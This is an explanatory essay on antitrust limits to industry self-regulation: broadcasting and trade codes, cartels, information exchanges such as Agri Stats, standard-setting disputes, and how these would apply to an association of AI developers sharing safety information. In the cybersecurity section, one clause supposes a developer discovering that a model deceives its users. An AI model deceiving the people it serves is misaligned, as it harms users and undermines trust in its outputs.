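The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade association of American television networks and stations, had run a Television Code since 1952. In 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed to it, and they accounted for an estimated 85% of viewing. The Justice Department sued in 1979 over three kinds of advertising rule in the code. The code capped commercials at 9½ minutes an hour in prime time for network affiliates. It limited the number of breaks per programme and announcements per break. It also forbade stations to show a commercial of less than 60 seconds for two or more products, unless it combined them into what looked like a single message.

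In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, Judge Harold Greene (1982) condemned the two-product rule per se but sent the cap on minutes to trial under the rule of reason, even though the cap looks like an output restriction and the two-product rule looks like a matter of taste. He was not sure that the code held down the number of commercials, because an hour has only sixty minutes and federal regulators already expected stations to limit advertising. He suggested that the parties compare subscribing stations with the rest. If stations outside the code ran just as many commercials, the cap probably had no effect.

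A hypothetical auction shows what the two-product rule did. A station sells nine and a half minutes of advertising as 19 half-minute spots and charges every winner the highest losing bid. Nine companies have one product each and will pay up to $80,000 for a spot. Ten companies have two products each and value advertising each product at $60,000. One more company will pay up to $40,000.

Without the rule, each two-product company advertises both products in one spot, which is worth $120,000 to it, and has no use for another. These companies buy ten spots and the one-product companies buy nine. The losing $40,000 bid sets the price of each spot, so the station collects $760,000 and viewers see 29 products.

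With the rule, the two-product companies need 20 spots to show the same 20 products. The nine bids of $80,000 still win, which leaves ten spots for 20 bids of $60,000. Ten of those bids lose, and the price rises to $60,000. The station now collects $1.14 million, 50% more, for the same nine and a half minutes. Even the one-product companies, which the rule does not restrict, pay an extra $20,000 each. Viewers see 19 products, ten fewer than before. Those ten appearances were worth $600,000 to the advertisers, and nobody receives that value.

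Greene reasoned the same way without the figures. He relied on a 1965 case in which macaroni makers had agreed on a recipe to use less durum wheat and push down its price. Rivals who manipulate demand interfere with the price just as rivals who manipulate supply do. The natural limits on airtime had saved the cap from per se condemnation, but they did not save this rule, because advertisers' need for time does not depend on how much of it exists. Greene thought the rule hurt small firms most. A firm with one successful product could not use a few seconds of its commercial to launch another, while a larger rival that could afford a full minute could promote as many products as it liked.

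That exemption also undid the association's defence that the rule reduced clutter on the screen. Two products in 30 seconds are no more cluttered than four in 60, yet the code allowed only the four, because the exemption depended on how much time the advertiser had bought.

The association appealed and then settled. Under the settlement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the association would drop all three kinds of rule and write no more rules on the amount, length or placement of advertising, though each station could still set its own limits. The department agreed not to oppose a request to vacate Greene's order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) contained no admission by either side. The code therefore counts as condemned, but no appeals court reviewed Greene's theory about demand, and the cap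 on minutes never went to trial.

### Warnings before violent programmes

In 1990 Congress gave the television industry a three-year antitrust exemption so that it could write voluntary guidelines on violence. The Association of Independent Television Stations adopted guidelines in June 1993, advising stations to show no more violence than the story needed, to take special care over children's programmes, and to consider broadcasting a warning before a violent programme. Before the exemption ran out that December, the association asked the Justice Department whether it could carry on. Its president, James Hedlund, wrote that it did not intend any discussion to lead to a boycott of a programme.

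The department cleared the guidelines in January 1994. By then every member of the association, and 53 stations outside it, had adopted them or had similar policies. Agreement was at least as wide as it had been under the broadcasters' code, but each station still chose its own programmes, and the guidelines did not change how much time a station sold or an advertiser had to buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request For Business Review Letter* (1994) also suggested that the guidelines would help competition, because parents who don't know what is coming may switch the television off, and a reliable warning may persuade them to leave it on. In a footnote, the department distinguished the broadcasters' case, which concerned rules that manipulated the supply of commercial time to raise its price.

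Pitofsky explained the two outcomes by self-interest. He said the broadcasters' rules plainly served their own financial interests, and that self-regulation is less worrying where that motive is absent. But the department's own theory was that warnings would increase viewing, which would also have benefited the stations. The difference seems to be that the stations could profit from the guidelines only if viewers were pleased with the result, whereas the broadcasters profited from the two-product rule even if viewers were not.

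The clearance was based on the association's own description of its plans. If hundreds of stations had promised not to buy violent series, such an agreement would have been harder to clear, because the producers of those series would have lost most of their customers outside the networks.

### Rules that expose a price cut

Greene had also pointed out that standard products make prices easier to compare, both for buyers and for makers who want to keep prices up. This happens, for example, when two makers sell plywood in the same grades. The sugar refiners of the 1920s already sold identical products, and they set about standardising everything else.

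Fifteen companies refined nearly all the imported raw sugar processed in the United States and supplied 70 to 80% of the refined sugar Americans ate. They had too much capacity, and in 1927 they sold at least 30% of their sugar at secret discounts. That December they formed the Sugar Institute. Its Code of Ethics, which they had discussed with Justice Department officials, required members to sell only at prices and on terms they had announced publicly.

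Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, drew on the private notes of a refinery's vice-president and concluded that the institute's main purpose was collusion, although it never fixed a price or gave a member a quota. A refiner who has agreed to keep prices high gains by undercutting the others, as long as they don't find out. The institute's rules removed ways to hide a discount. Members could not offer quantity discounts or long-term contracts. They had to report every sale of damaged sugar, since a refiner could otherwise ship good sugar to a favourite customer and bill it as damaged. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge and offered to pay the much higher railway rate, the institute refused because refiners could also hide rebates in barge freight charges.

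According to Genesove and Mullin, the refiners' Lerner index, the share of the price above the cost of making one more unit, doubled within a year. The margin on a hundred pounds of sugar rose 20 to 25 cents above its average for the previous three years. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, responded by moving entirely to foreign suppliers. Foreign refined sugar went from less than half a percent of American consumption to 6% in the institute's first year and almost 15% by 1933.

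In *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), the refiners said they had been cleaning up a dishonest trade. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the trade was in a bad state, and that competitors may cooperate to end abuses even if doing so steadies prices. It did not object to announcing prices in advance, which refiners had done for years. But it condemned the steps that held everyone to the announced price, because sellers of identical sugar can compete on little except price and terms. The refiners could have stopped lying to customers about discounts without abolishing the discounts. The members dissolved the institute after they lost.

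### Doctors' fees and dentists' advertisements

The American Medical Association's code of ethics once barred doctors from underbidding one another for a contract and from accepting pay that was "inadequate" compared with the usual local fees. These rules affected price directly, while others kept doctors from taking a salary from a hospital or health plan run by laymen. Pitofsky thought that such rules had done much to hold back alternatives to the doctor who practised alone and charged by the visit, so their main harm was that patients seldom had the chance to try a cheaper kind of medical care. The FTC condemned all of these rules in 1979, along with the association's limits on advertising.

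By then the association had softened its advertising rules and objected only to "self-laudatory" statements and claims of superior skill. The commission replied that little had changed, because all advertising praises the advertiser to some degree. Its order still let the association punish deceptive advertisements, as Miller stressed. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, which stood after the Supreme Court divided equally in 1982.

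The commission made the same argument against the California Dental Association and lost. About 19,000 of California's 26,000 licensed dentists belonged to the association, whose code banned only "false or misleading" advertising. The commission found that in practice the association objected to words such as "low" and "reasonable", to advertisements for across-the-board discounts, and to every claim about quality, true or not. The association even suppressed the phrase "gentle dentistry in a caring environment". A dentist who advertised a general discount had to list the regular fee for each service, which a witness said would take two pages of the telephone book.

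In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to allow a quick look at the association's advertising rules. The majority reasoned that people know little about dentistry and cannot easily compare dentists' fees. Patients cannot judge an offer of 20% off without knowing the starting price, and the offer might work precisely because it misleads. The majority also said the lower court should have measured output by how much dental care people get, so fewer advertisements did not prove a restriction. It therefore required evidence on whether the rules helped or hurt patients.

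Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the commission had enough evidence. The association's members made up more than 90% of the dentists in one part of the state, and the association had made almost no effort to separate true claims from false ones. He accepted that the amount of proof required should vary with the circumstances, so he and the majority disagreed mainly over how much dentistry differs from other trades.

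When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, Hall (2000) reviewed the record in *California Dental Association, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*. The commission relied on studies that linked advertising restrictions to higher prices for eyeglasses and legal services. The eyeglass findings came from restrictions on commercial practice as well as advertising, which were unlike the dentists' rules, and none of the studies tested similar rules in dentistry. Hall wanted data from the market for dental care, though not necessarily a study of these exact rules.

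The association's economist said that a common format lets patients compare prices. If one dentist offers $20 off bridge work and another offers 15% off, nobody can tell who is cheaper until both print their regular fees. Another witness, who managed his wife's practice, said that her fees were the highest in town but pensioners came anyway because she gave them 10% off. Hall gave this anecdote little weight, but she found that on balance the rules helped competition, and the court told the commission to dismiss its case.

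Her treatment of quality claims is the weakest part of the ruling. She found overwhelming evidence that patients care about quality when they choose a dentist, but faulted the commission because no one had shown that dentists who advertise quality provide it. Few plaintiffs could prove that about any trade. Leary drew the moderate lesson from the case that an association's claim to be fighting fraud will be considered, but that its rules should still catch little besides fraud.

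### Agreements to improve no faster

An agreement on the pace of improvement is hard to detect, and its effect is even harder to measure, because buyers can see a higher price but not a better product that was never released.

Car exhaust caused about 60% of American air pollution in the late 1960s, according to Time's *autos cooperation or conspiracy*, and the federal government had encouraged manufacturers to work together on devices to reduce it. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hinder and delay the devices since 1953. The government claimed that the companies shared their patents and agreed to install new devices only on jointly chosen dates, so none could gain by being first.

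Drivers get almost no benefit from the cleanliness of their own exhaust, so customers had little reason to push the companies to reduce emissions. The pressure had to come from regulators, who learn most about whether a device is feasible from a company that has already built it. Delaying emission controls therefore worked only if every company held back and told officials the same thing. The decree of October 1969 addressed both conditions. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), it barred the companies from sharing confidential emission-control technology or presenting a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

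The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing. New York City objected to the consent decree, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) ruled against the city. The Justice Department later agreed to let the decree lapse, but in 1981 the judge withdrew his approval because the parties had not followed the statutory procedure for changing it. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) replaced the decree, again without a trial, and no court ever found that the companies had delayed anything.

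The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, got further with a similar theory in July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car that uses more AdBlue emits less nitrogen oxide, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

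Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler all admitted taking part. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because it had never before treated an agreement on technical development alone as a cartel. It classed the agreement as a restriction "by object", the European counterpart of the per se rule, so it did not have to show how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been.

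The Commission did accept the engineers' work on a standard filler neck for the tank and on quality standards for the fluid. A common filler neck lets a driver refill anywhere and leaves each company free to build a cleaner car, whereas agreeing on tank size and range removed much of the incentive to build one.

### Counting the benefits in Europe

The ladder code sets a minimum standard, whereas the carmakers had agreed on a maximum. The European Commission cleared another agreement on a minimum standard in 1999, among makers of washing machines. Firms with more than 90% of European sales promised, through their trade association, to stop making or importing machines with the worst energy ratings. The Commission held that this restricted competition, because some people wanted those machines and would have less choice, but exempted the agreement under a treaty provision, now Article 101(3),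 that has no counterpart in the Sherman Act. An agreement qualifies if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place.

The Commission estimated that a typical buyer would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. It valued the avoided power-station pollution at €41 to €61 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and concluded that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It added that the environmental gain would have given consumers a fair share of the benefits even if buyers had saved nothing. It doubted that publicity campaigns or labels alone would achieve as much, and noted that makers would still compete on price, brand and performance.

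Dutch electricity producers failed the same test in 2013. As part of a national energy agreement, they planned to close five coal-fired power stations built in the 1980s, which had about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The Dutch competition authority calculated that the closures would raise electricity prices by an average of 0.9% between 2016 and 2021 and cost users about €75 million a year. It put the benefit of cleaner air at about €30 million a year, so users would have been about €45 million a year worse off.

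The authority gave the cut in carbon dioxide no value. European power stations need a permit for each tonne they emit, and the total number of permits was fixed, so other polluters could have bought and used any that the Dutch plants no longer needed. This assumption decided the case, because at the €41 a tonne that the Commission had used for washing machines, a net cut of about 1.1 million tonnes a year would have closed the gap, and one large coal station emits more than that. The government could have cancelled the spare permits but had not promised to. It later forced the old plants to close by raising the legal minimum efficiency.

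Both cases required evidence that the people who paid more got at least as much back. This was easy to show for washing machines, because the owner who pays the higher price also gets the lower bills. It was harder for coal. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands buys electricity and breathes the air, so the authority could weigh cleaner air against higher electricity prices, but it could not have counted a benefit that went mainly to people elsewhere. Similarly, under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only if buyers make up a substantial part of those who benefit, and buyers as a group must not end up worse off.

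### What an American court would do with those numbers

Most of this arithmetic would not help a defendant in the United States. The seven-to-one ratio that impressed the Commission does not measure a benefit to competition, so it would fail as a justification, as the engineers' safety argument did in 1978. It is also unclear whether gains to one group can excuse harm to another. In a 1963 bank merger case, the Supreme Court refused to let benefits in one market offset harm in another, and it has not settled whether the same limit applies to agreements under section 1.

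Lower electricity bills might count as a justification, since they go to the buyer and make the machine a better product. But European law already required a label with the machine's energy rating, and an American plaintiff would point to that label as a less restrictive alternative. The makers would need evidence that buyers ignore or misunderstand it. A court would probably condemn the coal pact without considering its justification, because a promise by rival producers to shut a tenth of a country's capacity plainly restricts output.

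The decision against the carmakers would carry over better to American law, because the Justice Department had attacked much the same conduct in 1969. An American judge could treat a promise not to build a cleaner car as an output restriction and condemn it per se. A more cautious judge might apply the rule of reason because the companies were also setting useful standards at the same meetings. The plaintiff would then have to prove that at least one of the companies would have sold a cleaner car if the others had not promised to hold back, which the Commission did not prove.

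## What members tell one another

The German carmakers promised one another not to sell cleaner cars than the law required. Firms can sometimes avoid competing without such a promise if each can see what the others are doing.

A ladder maker considering a price cut has to guess how soon its rivals will find out. Suppose each of the twelve makers sells 62,500 ladders a month at $50 and spends $30 on each, earning $1.25 million a month. One of them secretly offers hardware chains a price of $45 and doubles its sales, which raises its earnings by $625,000 to $1.875 million a month. When the other eleven notice, they match the price, sales return to 62,500 each, and every maker earns $937,500 a month, $312,500 less than at the start. If the secret lasts a year, the price-cutter earns $3.75 million more over two years than if it had stayed at $50. If the association circulates every member's prices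 weekly, the secret lasts only a week, and the price-cutter earns about $7.3 million less over the same period. A sensible maker will therefore keep its price at $50, and so will the other eleven, although they never agreed on a price.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act still applies to the ladder makers, because they agreed to exchange the figures. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that exchanging price information is not illegal per se, so a plaintiff normally has to show that the exchange harmed competition. The ladder makers gained what the Justice Department calls "market observability". The department explained the idea in its case against Agri Stats, a company that compiles data for meat processors (*United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc*, Federal Register, 2026). Firms that can watch one another may stop cutting prices because they expect rivals to respond. They can also start a cartel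 more easily, or catch members who cheat on an existing one.

Members can also use the same channel to share warnings. Suppose that each ladder maker gets three complaints about cracked rungs in one winter and blames the customers. If the makers pool their 36 complaints, they may find that every cracked rung came from the same aluminium supplier, which no maker could have worked out alone. But the warning is useful only if it is recent, detailed and accurate, and the department lists those same qualities among the signs of a dangerous exchange. A court therefore has to look at what the information is about, who gets it, and what the members do with it.

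### Two lumber associations

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Column Co. v. United States* (1921) concerned 365 hardwood producers in an "Open Competition Plan". The government lost a similar case against 22 makers of wooden flooring in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925).

| | American Column (condemned) | Maple Flooring (upheld) |
|---|---|---|
| Members' share | A third of American hardwood | About 70% of maple, beech and birch flooring |
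| What they reported | Every order and invoice, price lists, output, stock, and forecasts of output for the next two months | Sales, prices, output, stock and orders; the association added average costs and a book of freight rates |
| Age | Sales up to Tuesday, sent out by Saturday; new price lists at once | Completed sales only, reported weekly and sent back promptly |
| Names | Members and their customers | No customers; members appeared by mill number until July 1923 |
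| Readers | Members only, according to the majority | Members, government, banks, and buyers through trade journals |
| Advice on output | Repeated warnings against producing too much | None |

Market share cannot explain the results, because the association that won had twice the share of the one that lost. The age of the sales data doesn't explain much either, because both associations circulated data that was days or weeks old, recent enough to expose a price cut.

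The advice on output did the most damage to the hardwood producers' case. Their statistician, F. R. Gadd, wrote market letters, which members discussed at all but one or two of the 49 meetings they held in about a year. In May 1919, in a report titled "Stop, Look and Listen", he warned them that overproduction would be disastrous. He also asked members how the plan had helped them. One replied that he had raised his price for a certain oak by $6 per thousand feet after the first report showed him that others were getting more for it. Oak prices rose by between 33% and 296% that year, depending on the variety. The Court found no written agreement on price or output but inferred one from this evidence.

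Justice Brandeis, who had written the opinion in the grain traders' case three years earlier, dissented. He said the mills seemed to have ignored the warnings, since they had bought new machinery and run at night to produce more. He also noted that prices were rising everywhere and that heavy rain had kept loggers out of the forests. He thought the plan helped competition, because a small mill in the backwoods otherwise knew far less than the big-city dealer buying its lumber. If the law forbade small firms to pool what they knew, they might merge instead.

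Brandeis and the majority even disagreed about who could read the reports. The majority wrote that they went only to sellers, while he wrote that the association hid nothing from buyers and sent every report to the Justice Department and the FTC. Both may have been right, since the government's copies were of little use to a lumber buyer who didn't know to ask for them. The flooring makers avoided this argument because trade journals that published their figures reached at least 90% of their customers.

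Earlier associations with the same name had given members production quotas and set a minimum price at cost plus 10%, with penalties for selling below it. The new association circulated average costs and freight rates, so a member could still easily work out the old minimum price. It also kept identifying mills by number until after the government sued. But the government did not prove that anyone had used the figures to fix prices, and members usually charged less than outsiders did. Justice Harlan Stone wrote for the majority that restraint begins when firms improperly use information through "concerted action". Three justices dissented, and one of them, James McReynolds, thought ordinary knowledge of human greed was enough to predict how the arrangement would end.

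*Maple Flooring* probably protects an association less today than its wording suggests. Justice Stone looked for an agreement to raise prices or cut output, or for an exchange of information that would inevitably lead to one. The government now argues that an exchange can weaken competition without any further agreement. Firms with 70% of a market would be an obvious target.

### Agri Stats

The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the case. The company collected data from the accounts of the biggest American chicken, pork and turkey processors, checked it, sorted it into common categories, and sent it back as reports. The data in some weekly sales reports was six to 13 days old. The reports showed a processor how its price for a particular pack of chicken breasts compared with the national average, how much more it would earn by charging the average,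 and how it ranked among the sellers, of whom there were only two in some categories.

The Agri Stats program was close to the hardwood plan, with a paid consultant in place of Gadd. Agri Stats named the participating companies, refused to sell the reports to grocers and restaurants, and advised competing processors on how to use them. According to the complaint, a pork executive summed up its advice as "Just raise your price." In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that it made no sense to expand because he could see from Agri Stats that nobody else was going to.

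Enforcers usually treat an information exchange as evidence of some other agreement, such as price-fixing. Suits over the effects of the exchange itself have been rare, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). A trial in the Agri Stats case would have tested such a claim, but the parties settled in May 2026, about a week and a half before it was due to start. The settlement becomes final only if the court finds that it serves the public interest. Until then, a court order of May 18 requires Agri Stats to follow its terms.

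The settlement sorts information by risk:

- Agri Stats must stop its sales reports altogether. A subsidiary may go on publishing national chicken prices, as long as it sells them to anyone who asks.
- Reports on costs and output may contain averages but no participants' names or rankings. A processor may learn which quarter of the field it falls in.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days must have passed since any production decision it reflects.
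- Agri Stats must sell most reports to buyers, farmers and workers at no more than the average price that a processor with one plant pays.
- Processors may keep some technical figures to themselves, including bird deaths, medication use and the temperature of the scalding tank. They may also compare feed recipes plant by plant, without names.

The department accepted private sharing of figures on animal deaths but banned private sharing of prices, even old, anonymous ones. A safety body can learn more from that distinction than from the 45-day rule. A monitor will check compliance for up to seven years.

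The limits on averages are weaker than they look. A report that covers at least half of national sales must draw on at least three processors, and none may supply more than 70% of the data. Three firms supplying 70%, 15% and 15% would meet these limits. If either small firm subtracted its own figures, the largest would account for 82% of the rest. The antitrust agencies' guidance for health care surveys, withdrawn in 2023, was stricter. The agencies asked for at least five firms, none with more than a quarter of the data, and figures more than three months old.

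The advocacy group Economic Liberties condemned the settlement, objecting that processors can still post sensitive figures on a website for rivals to read, and that Agri Stats can keep sending consultants to competing processors if they avoid advice on price. One critic told Agri-Pulse that the terms give processors an incentive to publish more (*Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*). Publication would at least help a grocer who is paying too much to bargain for the average price. It would not help in the ladder example, where weekly prices discourage a price cut whether or not customers can read them. Publication helps most where buyers are strong and there are many sellers, but the meat industry has only a few big sellers.

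### Warnings about attacks

Companies cannot wait 45 days to share news of computer attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement saying that antitrust law should not get in the way of legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. They said this information is usually technical, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software or the network address behind an attack, and reveals little to rivals about prices, output or business plans. The agencies said they would apply the rule of reason and expected few problems.

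The 2014 statement relied on a business review letter from 2000, in which the department cleared an Electric Power Research Institute plan for energy companies to exchange information on computer threats and weaknesses. The plan excluded prices and business plans from the exchange and let each company choose its own equipment. When the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in 2024, they left the 2014 statement in place, but like any policy statement, it does not stop a customer or a rival from suing.

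Congress addressed that gap in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which private firms do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act does not protect price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. It also does not cover information about a ladder defect. If AI developers shared information, the Act would cover details of an attempt to steal a model over a network, but probably not a discovery that a model deceives its users.

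The protection lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months, then extended it to September 30, 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it again, firms that share warnings after that date depend on the 2014 statement and the rule of reason. They would probably still win a lawsuit over sharing a list of hostile network addresses, but without the exemption they might have to pay to defend it first, and a cautious company lawyer may advise against sharing for that reason alone.

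### Sorting six items

Suppose five competing AI developers form a safety body somewhat like the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of such firms. It might circulate any of the six items below, listed from least to most antitrust risk.

1. *A test method.* A procedure for measuring how often a model gives dangerous medical advice says nothing about any member's product or plans. The body can usually publish it, which also lets outsiders use it. It becomes a problem if members promise not to use a better test.

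2. *A past incident.* If a customer used one member's model to break into a bank, the others need to know quickly how it happened. They do not need the customer's contract or what it paid. The body should also be careful about naming other firms. In 1914 the Supreme Court condemned an association of lumber retailers for circulating a list of wholesalers who sold directly to the public, because members predictably stopped buying from them. A report that a supplier's software has a flaw is different, but members should each decide what to do about the supplier.

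3. *An anonymised failure rate.* Reliability is something that customers pay for, so this is closer to competition than an incident report. The number of firms matters a great deal. If two developers learn that their average failure rate is 4%, the one with 3% knows that its rival has 5%. With five firms the average hides each member better, although a developer that finds it is already ahead may still stop improving. Publishing the average would let customers press the laggards, provided that each developer also tells them its own rate.

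4. *An unreleased test score.* A score on a general test of ability shows rivals how good a product will be before anyone can buy it. A developer that sees it is comfortably ahead can put off its next release or spend less on it. There can be a strong safety reason for sharing a score if it reveals a dangerous ability, but members could then report only that a model had crossed an agreed danger line. They could also give the full result to a government tester. Either would be a less restrictive alternative.

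5. *A planned release date.* The Justice Department accused the American carmakers of installing pollution controls only on jointly chosen dates, and a shared calendar would make that kind of arrangement easy. A developer that knows nobody else will release a model before June has little reason to release its own in March. Security teams may need advance notice of a model that is good at finding software flaws, and the developer can warn them without telling its rivals.

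6. *Planned training spend.* Training is the computation that produces a model, and the budget for it helps to determine how capable next year's product will be. These figures resemble the hardwood mills' production forecasts. If each developer can see that the others are not increasing their budgets, none of them has to. Some lawyers might rank release dates as worse because customers feel a delay directly. But a budget reveals a rival's plans further ahead, when the other developers still have time to cut their own, and it is hard to think of a safety purpose that requires rivals to see it. A government that wants to know how large the next models will be can ask each developer separately.

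## Who may join and who decides

When the twelve ladder makers pooled their complaints, they learned which supplier's aluminium was cracking. A maker outside the association would have gone on buying it. Members therefore have a reason to keep rivals out, which grows stronger as the association becomes more useful. If they have to let a rival in, they may still be able to outvote it.

### Newspapers that priced out their rivals

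The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative through which newspapers share news and the cost of gathering it. In the 1940s its by-laws forbade members to give AP's reports, or the "spontaneous" news of their own districts, to non-members. A member that broke this rule risked a $1,000 fine, suspension or expulsion, with no appeal. According to the Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the by-laws bound 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, and those members had 83% of the total circulation.

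A newspaper that would not compete with an AP member could join for free if the directors approved. One that would compete with a member needed that member's consent. Without that consent, the applicant had to win a majority vote, give up exclusive rights to any other news service, and pay 10% of all the regular fees AP had collected since 1900 from the papers it would compete with. For a new morning paper in New York, that payment was $1,432,142.73.

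AP charged a newcomer more to join if it had a rival member in town, though serving it cost AP no more. The trial court concluded that AP had designed the payment to compensate members for the value their membership would lose. The Supreme Court condemned the by-laws on their face, without a trial. AP pointed out that other agencies sold news and that some papers managed without its reports. The Court replied that a combination of rivals can break the law without controlling anything indispensable. It added that rivals cannot make a plan to stifle competition lawful by "adopting a membership device".

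AP had changed its membership rules over the decades, but every version let a newspaper make it harder for its own competitor to join. Members once had an absolute veto over competitors, which the Illinois Supreme Court held to be a restraint of trade. AP then re-formed in New York and turned the veto into a "right of protest" that only four-fifths of all members could override. It added the fee and the majority vote in 1942, after the Justice Department had begun to investigate.

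The remedy was milder than the Court's language. AP could still choose its members, but it could no longer let an applicant's local rivals decide, and its by-laws had to state that an applicant's effect on competition would not be considered. The trial court suspended AP's ban on supplying outsiders only until AP complied. The Supreme Court upheld this, although the government wanted the suspension to be permanent. An industry body may therefore be able to reserve its benefits for members if rivals can join on the same terms as anyone else.

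Charles Rule, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the late 1980s, argued in *Business Self-Regulation* (1989) that firms that have paid for a new technology and risked failure may need to keep others from using it, because otherwise nobody would pay for the next one. That reasoning would justify charging a thirteenth ladder maker a thirteenth of the cost of the testing laboratory, but not a fee that depended on which member the newcomer would compete with.

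### An expulsion without a hearing

Northwest Wholesale Stationers, the buying cooperative in the 1985 case, served about 100 office-supply shops. Other shops could buy from it at the same price, but only members got a share of its profits at the end of the year. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery, which had belonged for twenty years. They gave it no notice, hearing or explanation. The cooperative later said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific said the members already knew about the change and were punishing it for running its own wholesale business.

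The Ninth Circuit condemned the expulsion per se because Pacific had not had a hearing. It took this rule from *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), where the exchange had relied on a federal statute to excuse a boycott. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the antitrust laws do not require a hearing. A hearing could not save an expulsion that was illegal per se, and the lack of one could not turn an otherwise lawful expulsion into a per se violation. For per se treatment, Pacific had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed, and it had not tried. In its last year as a member, Pacific received about $10,000 in rebates and had sales of roughly $7.6 million.

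The Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason. It added that the case "might be more troubling" if the cooperative's stated reason was a pretext for handicapping a competitor.

This decision is hard to square with the one against AP. In 1945 the Court refused to ask whether AP's news was indispensable, but in 1985 it required something close to indispensability before it would apply the per se rule. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the later opinion, dealt with the conflict by listing AP among the dominant groups that had denied rivals something important. Rule's test would have made exclusions even harder to condemn. Where an exclusion did not help members collude, he would condemn it only if competition in the market was already weak, the body controlled access to the whole market, and it had no legitimate reason for the exclusion. Losing access to a preferable part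 of the market would not be enough. AP might have won under that test, since some newspapers did survive without it.

Later courts have tended to read the AP case narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Kjersti Flaa, a journalist who had been refused membership of the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which then ran the Golden Globe awards. The judges noted, in a passage reproduced in Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, an index of later citations, that AP was a large organisation that expressly forbade its members to deal with outsiders. A small body that keeps fewer benefits to its members has more freedom to refuse applicants.

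### A packed meeting

Joining an association does little for a firm that is always outvoted. In 1980 nearly all American electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its use in the National Electrical Code. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

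According to the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies signed up 230 new members to vote against plastic conduit and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, plastic would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

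Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no rule. It also found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, and there was scientific reason to fear that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. The jury still held Allied liable because it had subverted the process and harmed competition. The damages were $3.8 million before tripling.

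The Supreme Court considered only Allied's claim that it was immune because it had been trying to influence the governments that copy the code into law. The Court rejected the claim and expressly declined to set out general rules of liability for standard-setting, but its remarks on procedure have been influential. Justice Brennan wrote that courts tolerate private standards on the understanding that the process is nonpartisan, and that an association cannot excuse its members' conduct by adopting rules with no safeguards against bias. Allied could have argued its case to the meeting as forcefully as it liked, with evidence, but it exposed itself to liability by bringing in its own voters.

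The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987, so the worry about tall buildings was probably more than an excuse, though it did not last. The vote would have mattered less under the kind of standard Rule preferred, which sets a level of performance instead of dictating a design. If the code had limited the fumes any conduit could give off, Indian Head could have qualified by passing a test, though the members would still have had to agree on the limit.

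### One letter about boilers

A single committee member can do as much damage as 230 recruits if buyers trust him to say what a code means. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s, requires a heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a newcomer, Hydrolevel, brought out one with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not shut the boiler down unnecessarily. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important McDonnell & Miller customer, a gas company in Brooklyn.

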